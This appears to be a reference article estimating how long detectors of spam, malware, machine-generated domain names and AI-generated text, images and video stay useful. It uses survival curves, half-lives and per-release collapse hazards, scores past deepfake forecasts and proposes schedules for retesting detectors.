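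Free access to a detector helps evaders because they can revise an item until it passes. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, a spammer who could send test messages had to add far fewer words. Access matters most when a detector is never updated, because a disguise that works once will keep working, whereas an update may force the evader to start again. But Gmail and reCAPTCHA have lasted even though anyone can test them. Thakur and colleagues note that hiding a detector does not protect it against new generators.

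### Evidence, keys and costs

Evidence from outside the content, such as a sender's address or a visitor's browsing history, is useful because changing the content doesn't change it. But reputations go out of date, and a newly hijacked computer doesn't have a bad one yet, so this evidence mainly helps detectors that are kept up to date. Signed records are an exception, because software can check an old signature without being updated for new generators.

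A secret key can keep a watermark reader useful as new generators replace old ones, even if the reader is never updated, because it tests for a pattern that the operator chose and can keep adding to new models. The key doesn't protect against thorough rewriting or a switch to a generator without the watermark, and watermark readers are too new to have been shown to last in practice.

A detector, whether frozen or maintained, can stay useful after evaders have learned to beat it if evasion is still a burden to them. reCAPTCHA v2 is the clearest case. Steganalysis also burdens evaders, since a cautious sender has to hide shorter messages. Spam filters are a partial exception, because the burden they place on spammers is too small to explain why the filters have stayed useful for so long.

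### A test on malware classifiers

Malware classifiers offer a partial test of this pattern because it was not based on them. They learn from labelled apps, so they should fit the malware of their training period. Antivirus companies eventually identify much of the new malware, which provides fresh labels. The pattern therefore predicts that a classifier will have a short useful life if it is never updated and a longer one if it is maintained.

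Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, trained classifiers on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each of the next 24 months. About 10% of the apps were malware, which they considered realistic. They scored each month by F1 and summarised the results as the area under time (AUT). If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months,

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × sum from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1 of (*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)) / 2.

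For example, monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 have midpoints of 0.7 and 0.5, which average to an AUT of 0.6. A classifier that scored 0.6 every month would have the same AUT, so the measure doesn't show whether a classifier is declining.

The next table compares two classifiers. The first column of results comes from a conventional test, in which the training and test sets both include apps from all three years.

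| Classifier | F1, years mixed | AUT, frozen | AUT, 1% of new apps labelled monthly | AUT, all new apps labelled monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Both frozen classifiers did much worse than the conventional test suggested. Labelling the 1% of new apps that DREBIN classified with the least certainty (709 over two years) gave 54% of the improvement from labelling all 71,988. A maintained detector may therefore need relatively few labels if its developer chooses them well.

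An extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024), followed DREBIN and a deep-learning version of it for 48 months. Without updates, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49, so deep learning no longer looked more durable, as it had in the original two-year test. Monthly retraining on all new apps raised the AUTs to 0.79 and 0.82. The decline was uneven. DREBIN's AUT fell to 0.31 in months 25–27, recovered to 0.55 in months 43–45 without any update, and then dropped to 0.14.

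The same study found that detectors of Windows malware lost less accuracy, possibly because Windows changes more slowly than Android. If so, a detector's life also depends on how fast its surroundings change, which its designer doesn't control. A detector of malicious PDF files also stayed accurate, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

New labels slow a detector's decline but don't stop it. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested malware classifiers on apps dated up to 2025. A method that received 400 new labels each month had an F1 score of 96% on apps from 2014 and 71% on those from 2018–2025. Classifiers that were not updated scored at most 48% in the later period. Legitimate apps had changed even more than malware. Changes in human writing can mislead a text detector in a similar way.

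Kamol and colleagues also combined an app's code features, its behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. For one frozen classifier, this raised F1 from 36% to 48% on apps from 2018–2025 but didn't help on apps from 2016–2017. The comparison is biased towards combining evidence, because the 48% is for the combination that did best in the test.

Systems that aren't trained on past malware samples seem to age more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that examine what an app does when it runs. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a classifier trained on apps from 2011–2016 fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar result for another agent system, whose F1 score stayed above 84% for five years. This agrees with the idea that detectors fitted closely to their training samples become outdated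 sooner. But the models behind these agents were presumably trained after 2021, and their training data may have included information about the malware in the tests, so the results don't show how well a system frozen in 2016 would have aged.

### A test on machine-generated domain names

Malware on a hijacked computer often contacts its controller through a domain name. Defenders can block a single name, so some malware calculates thousands of possible names, and the controller registers a few of them. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained detectors on names from 2017–2019 and tested them on names from each later year. DRIFT is their own detector, and Endgame and MIT are older neural networks.

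| Detector | Missed, 2020 | Missed, 2025 | FPR, 2020 | FPR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | 5.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| MIT | 7.0% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Language model (Llama 3, 8B) | 19.1% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% |

Misses rose gradually in the first three detectors, without the sudden collapses seen in some text detectors. False alarms roughly tripled as legitimate domain names changed, which would be the more serious problem for anyone who blocks domains automatically. The language model's error rate hardly changed over time, but it was too high for the model to be useful, so a stable error rate is not enough to give a detector a long useful life.

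DRIFT also did worse on malware families absent from its training data, missing 14.4% of their names, compared with 5.2% of all generated names. Updating the detectors every year reduced their errors, but Lee and colleagues also found that errors rose again within a year or two of training, so detectors need a continuing supply of new labels.

Evidence from outside the domain name was less dependable than the record of spam filters would suggest. An infected computer can often be identified because it looks up many unregistered domain names. Lee and colleagues point out that this evidence is missing if the malware is dormant or generates so few names that the attackers can register them all.

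### How far the comparison can be trusted

Thirteen types of detector are too few to isolate the effects of eight properties, which could combine in 256 ways even if each were only present or absent. The types are also not independent, because advances in neural networks both defeated several kinds of CAPTCHA and changed steganalysis.

Some properties also often occur together. Large email providers have fresh labels, information about senders and money for maintenance, so we can't tell from their long record which mattered most. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence. Pendlebury and colleagues varied the number of new labels, Lowd and Meek varied the spammer's access, and Nakajima and Mizuno varied the model versions used for training. The conclusions about labels, access and fit are therefore better supported than those about outside evidence and costs, which depend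 more on comparing histories.

Detectors that failed publicly are easier to find than those that kept working without attracting attention, a bias that also affected the list of CAPTCHA breaks. Products that disappeared with little notice are also missing, which biases the record in the other direction. Because of these biases, the lifespans in the table are unreliable as averages. The biases matter less for the malware and domain-name studies, which tested the same detectors in every period whether or not they failed.

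Hindsight is harder to remove. Once a detector has failed on one generator, it is easy to decide that it fitted another too closely, and *REALIS* shows that a detector's training data doesn't reliably predict which generators will be difficult. The malware and domain-name tests only partly solve this, since their results had already been published. In a stricter test, people would fill in the table for new detectors before anyone knows how long the detectors last.

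The best-supported conclusion is that fresh labels prolong a maintained detector's life, because the effect appears in controlled tests on spam, malware and AI-written text. There is also good evidence that a mismatch between the training data and current content matters more than age alone. Because of how the test works, a secret key should help a detector stay useful when generators change, but no long record confirms this. None of this evidence is precise enough to estimate how many months a given property adds.

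## Estimating how long a detector will last

Any forecast of how long a detector will last depends on an assumption about how detectors fail. The assumption may be only that new cases will resemble old ones, or it may be that detectors decay steadily or face a constant risk of sudden collapse. Forecasts based on different assumptions can differ by years.

### A survival curve for CAPTCHAs

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates what share of cases last to a given age, even if some have not ended yet. At each age *t* at which something ends, let *n* be the number of cases still under observation just before and *d* the number that end. Then

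share surviving to *t* = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all such ages up to *t*.

A scheme still in use counts towards *n* up to its last known age, then drops out without counting as a failure. Statisticians call such a case "censored".

Of the eight CAPTCHA schemes with known breaks, five are censored: reCAPTCHA v2 at 12 years, hCaptcha at 7, GeeTest at 6, Microsoft's at 5 and Megaupload's at 1. EZ-Gimpy ended after 4 years, when seven schemes were under observation, so the share surviving fell to 6/7, or 86%. reCAPTCHA v1 ended after about 6 years, when five were left, which reduced the share to 86% × 4/5 = 69%. Yahoo's second scheme had ended by year 10, when two were left, which halved the share to 34%. The median life is therefore 10 years. Ignoring the censored schemes would give a median of 6.

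The same method gives the time to the first serious published break. This estimate excludes GeeTest because its dates are unknown, and it censors hCaptcha at 2 years because hCaptcha may have been running longer before its break.

| Years after deployment | No serious published break | Still in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 100% |
| 4 | 43% | 86% |
| 6 | 0% | 69% |
| 10 | 0% | 34% |

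The curves are very uncertain because there are so few schemes. A standard 95% interval for the share unbroken after two years runs from about 6% to 80%. One date can also change the result. If Yahoo replaced its second scheme after 5 years instead of 10, the service curve would never fall below 54%, so it would have no median. The first column is also biased, because it includes only schemes that somebody eventually broke.

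If people use a frozen detector's verdicts as evidence, the median time to a break, two years, is the better starting point for estimating how long it will last, because broken CAPTCHAs stayed in service mainly as a deterrent.

### A half-life for accuracy

If a detector loses a constant share of its performance in each period, its decline is exponential and has a half-life. Two measurements, *a*₀ and *a*₁, taken a time *T* apart, are enough to calculate it:

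half-life = *T* × ln 2 / ln(*a*₀/*a*₁).

The table applies this formula to two detectors. The first is the video detector that Richings and colleagues tested on two sets of fakes, eight months apart. The second is RINE, one of the image detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues ran on two groups of posts from X, 30 months apart.

| Detector and measure | Earlier | Later | Share kept | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
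| Video detector, AUC above 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.402 | 81% | 26 months |
| Video detector, TPR | 98.7% | 64.2% | 65% | 13 months |
| RINE, accuracy above 50% | 24.2 points | 4.0 points | 17% | 12 months |
| RINE, TPR | 74.7% | 39.3% | 53% | 32 months |

The video detector's half-life is 3.3 test intervals by AUC, about twice the 1.6 intervals by TPR. For RINE, the two half-lives differ by a factor of nearly three, and TPR gives the longer one. RINE wrongly flags about 30% of real images, so it is no better than chance once its TPR falls to 30%, but a half-life based on TPR assumes it still has some detection ability to lose.

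Half-lives also tend to overstate useful life. A platform that needs to catch 80% of fakes can't keep using a detector until its TPR has halved. At the video detector's rate of decay, the TPR would fall below 80% after about four months.

Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the decline is exponential. Giakoumoglou and colleagues published averages for image detectors that allow a rough check, because they can be split by generator release date into three periods: up to June 2024, the second half of 2024, and later. The mean AUC of DINO-MAC fell fairly smoothly, from 0.976 to 0.928 and then 0.856. A half-life can't describe the results for a retrained RINE, whose mean AUC rose from 0.849 to 0.906 before falling to 0.837.

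The term "half-life" is sometimes used without any measured decay. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested detectors of machine-written code on seven generators and 18 programming problems. Two of the detectors called almost everything AI-generated, including the human code. Djire takes this as evidence of obsolescence, but one of the two, GPT-Sniffer, was designed to detect ChatGPT's code and failed on that too, which newer generators can't explain.

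### The risk of collapse at each release

Text detectors in Nakajima and Mizuno's date-ordered test mostly held up but occasionally collapsed, so a half-life describes them badly. It is better to assume that each new release has the same chance, *h*, of causing a collapse. This chance is called the hazard, and a detector's probability of surviving *k* releases is (1 − *h*)ᵏ.

Two collapses in 20 releases give a hazard of 10%. The median life is the number of releases at which the probability of survival reaches one half:

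ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 releases.

Two events are too few to estimate the hazard precisely. An exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, so the median life could be anywhere from about 2 to 56 releases.

These figures describe a detector that its developer had retrained on every earlier version from the same company. They estimate how long such a detector works before it fails on a new release, after which the developer can retrain it. A detector that isn't retrained would usually fail sooner.

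The result also depends on what counts as a collapse. The detector trained on earlier models caught 85.5% of GPT-5.1's rewrites, which is too few for a user who needs 90%. Counting that as a failure gives at least three failures in 20 and a median life of no more than about four releases.

The releases are also not independent. Three versions of GPT-5.6 came out on the same day and probably write alike, and both collapses happened with the first model of a new generation or family. Such a release is probably much riskier than a minor update, although it is easy to draw that distinction correctly in hindsight.

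Different detectors can also fail at different releases. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram identified only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors did not collapse at GPT-5.4. So if someone else's detector still works after a release, a journal can't assume that its own does.

### From releases to months

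A detector's expected life in months is its expected life in releases multiplied by the average number of months between releases. OpenAI's models in the study came out 4.3 months apart on average from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 2.1 months apart from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The table assumes a hazard of 10% and counts models released on the same day as one release.

| Releases that matter to the user | Average gap | Median time to a collapse | Chance of a collapse within a year |
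|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 to August 2025 | 4.3 months | 28 months | 25% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | 2.1 months | 14 months | 45% |
| OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, August 2025 to August 2026 | 1.3 months | 9 months | 61% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its calendar life halves between the first row and the second because OpenAI released models twice as fast. The third row is a rougher estimate, since the hazard figure comes from detectors trained on one company's models at a time. But it is closer to what a school faces, because a school can't choose which company's chatbot its students use.

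A new model matters only once people use it, and adoption also seems to be getting faster. Trišović found that researchers' use of language models, excluding writing assistance, peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years after for models from 2023.

### When stronger models help detection

Progress in AI produces better detectors as well as new generators. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models who had supplied a document's wording and who had supplied its ideas. The share of correct answers to both questions rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 59% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Someone who switched to the best available model each year would have seen detection improve.

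This doesn't make any one model last longer as a detector, and not everyone can switch. The best open-weight model, which a school could run without sending students' work to another company, got 63%, only slightly more than GPT-5.2. The prompt also matters. In Djire's test on code, GPT-5-mini had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.95 when asked a simple question, but only 0.25 to 0.40 when told to consider vocabulary and purpose first.

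Retraining also now takes little computing power. Ren and colleagues could train a detector in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They also tested a method that adapts to incoming texts without labels. It starts with texts known to be human and a batch of new submissions, then looks for a boundary that keeps the known human texts on one side and puts as many submissions as possible on the other, which is treated as the machine side. If many people use the same new model or rewriting tool, their texts resemble each other and end up on the machine side.

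This method caught 93.3% of text rewritten to evade detection. Pangram caught 27.0% of that text, down from 96.0% of ordinary machine text. The method compares batches of text, so a conference with thousands of submissions could use it, but a teacher with one suspicious essay could not. It also needs human texts that are still typical of how people write, which are harder to obtain than computing time.

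The net effect probably depends on whether users can keep changing detectors. Those who can may see detection improve for some years, but a detector that someone buys and leaves alone will become outdated sooner.

### How past forecasts turned out

Researchers have made few public forecasts about detection that are precise enough to score. One of the clearest came from Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who makes deepfakes. In a CNBC interview that his institute posted on 20 September 2019, he predicted that deepfakes would look perfectly real within 6 to 12 months (USC ICT, *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes*). According to WBUR (2019), he had previously expected this to take two to three years. He also said there would soon be "no way that we can actually detect" them (HotHardware, *'Perfectly Real' Deepfake Videos Could Be Just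 6 Months Away*).

Li's forecast about detection was wrong, at least in the short term. Richings and colleagues' fairly simple detector caught 98.7% of fakes from a dataset released in 2024, after they had trained it on similar fakes. Li's forecast about appearance is harder to judge without a test from 2020, but people could still identify pictures from early, 2022 versions of Midjourney as AI-generated 71% of the time.

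Siwei Lyu, another deepfake researcher, made a narrower forecast while at the University at Albany, which he left in 2020. He expected fake videos to become undetectable to the naked eye within two years, according to TheWrap's *Deepfake Videos Could Become Undetectable Within the Next 2 Years, Experts Say*. The Midjourney result suggests this was too early, although it concerns still images. He was right about the direction, since people now do little better than guessing on images from recent models.

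In December 2025 Lyu predicted in Fortune (2025) that deepfakes would begin reacting to people in real time during 2026. That seems to have happened. By June, Hany Farid was describing how a criminal without technical skills could impersonate anyone online using a photograph and ten seconds of audio, according to a profile excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026).

In *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos*, Schaper quotes Farid's forecast that the human visual system will be "utterly useless" for this task within a year or two.

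| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 2019: deepfakes look perfectly real in 6–12 months | September 2020 | Probably too early |
| Li, 2019: detection soon impossible | No exact date | Wrong for retrained detectors |
| Lyu, 2020 or earlier: undetectable by eye within two years | 2022 at the latest | Probably too early |
| Lyu, 2025: deepfakes react in real time in 2026 | December 2026 | Apparently right |
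| Farid, 2026: human vision useless within a year or two | June 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |

Reporters tend to pick striking predictions, and none of these concerns text, so the list is weak evidence of how accurate experts are in general. It is still a reason to separate forecasts about what people can detect by eye from forecasts about what software can detect. Farid remained confident that, given time, he could solve almost any case with forensic tools. But a false post does most of its damage within about 20 minutes, so even an accurate method can be too slow to prevent it.

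### Estimates for five kinds of detector

The ranges below are this reference's judgements, intended to contain the true value about four times in five. A classifier's useful life starts at the date of the newest generator in its training data and ends when it catches less than 80% of ordinary content from generators in common use, at a false positive rate the user can accept. The useful life of a flaw check ends when most new AI-generated content lacks the flaw.

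| Detector | Estimated life | Main evidence | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for one visible flaw | 6 months to 3 years | Single spam rules had a half-life of about 19 months; people's accuracy on images fell from 71% to 54% | Shorter if developers can fix the flaw with more training data; longer if the fix is expensive |
| Frozen classifier | 2 months to 2 years | The video detector would fall below 80% in about 4 months; a text detector trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% after 23 months | Shorter after a new type of generator or a jump in vocabulary; longer with varied training data |
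| Maintained classifier | 2 months to 4 years until the next collapse; 3 to 10 years or more for the product | Two collapses in 20 releases; the long records of spam filters and rich models | Shorter if verified human text runs out or cheaper general-purpose models replace it; longer if developers retrain before new models spread |
| Watermark reader | 3 to 10 years or more, for lightly edited output from one operator | The signal does not depend on how well the generator writes, but no long record exists | A leaked key, or an operator that stops adding the mark |
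| Check of signed records | 5 to 20 years | Email signatures have stayed useful; checking does not depend on the generator | Stolen signing keys or a weakness in the signature algorithm |

The range of 2 months to 4 years for a maintained classifier comes from a 10% hazard and OpenAI's recent release pace. It accounts for chance but not for uncertainty about the hazard. The longer estimate for the product assumes that AI-generated content will keep differing from human work in ways a detector can learn. Richings and colleagues call this their most significant assumption and warn that it may fail.

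The last two estimates apply only to content that still carries a mark or a record. The classifier estimates assume that nobody is trying to escape detection. A frozen classifier's useful life may be close to zero if a determined evader can test it freely.

### When to test again

Estimates of how long a detector will last should count from the release date of the newest generator in its published test, not from the publication date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model named was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. At OpenAI's recent pace, about four more releases would occur in that time. With a hazard of 10% per release, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them had caused a collapse before publication.

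A user can then choose how much risk to accept between tests. If *q* is the acceptable chance of a collapse before the next test, the number of releases to allow is

ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *h*).

With *q* at 20% and *h* at 10%, this gives 2.1 releases, or 3 to 4.5 months at the recent paces in the conversion table. With *h* at the top of its 95% interval, the result is less than one release. A sensible rule is therefore to retest whenever a widely used company releases a major model, and at least every three months.

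The test for missed content can be small. Suppose a detector normally catches 95% of machine-made texts, and the user runs it on 100 texts from the new model, generated the way people would use that model. Twelve or more misses should prompt action. If the detector still catches 95%, the chance of that many misses is less than 1%, but if its catch rate has fallen to 80%, the chance is about 99%. The sample should also include some texts from older models.

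Checking for false accusations takes more work. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, a user needs about 300 texts known to be human-written, with none flagged. For a rate below 0.1%, the user needs about 3,000, again with none flagged. These should include recent writing from the people whose work the detector will check. An annual check may be enough if the detector stays the same, but the user should repeat it before relying on a new version, a changed threshold or, if the detector is a general-purpose model, a changed prompt.

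Users should also test a detector immediately when a new model's vocabulary differs greatly from its predecessors', when a popular rewriting tool appears, or when the share of items flagged suddenly falls. For watermarks and signed records, they should test when a key leaks or platforms change how they process files. A user who can't run these tests should set an expiry date when adopting the detector and stop using its verdicts as evidence on that date.
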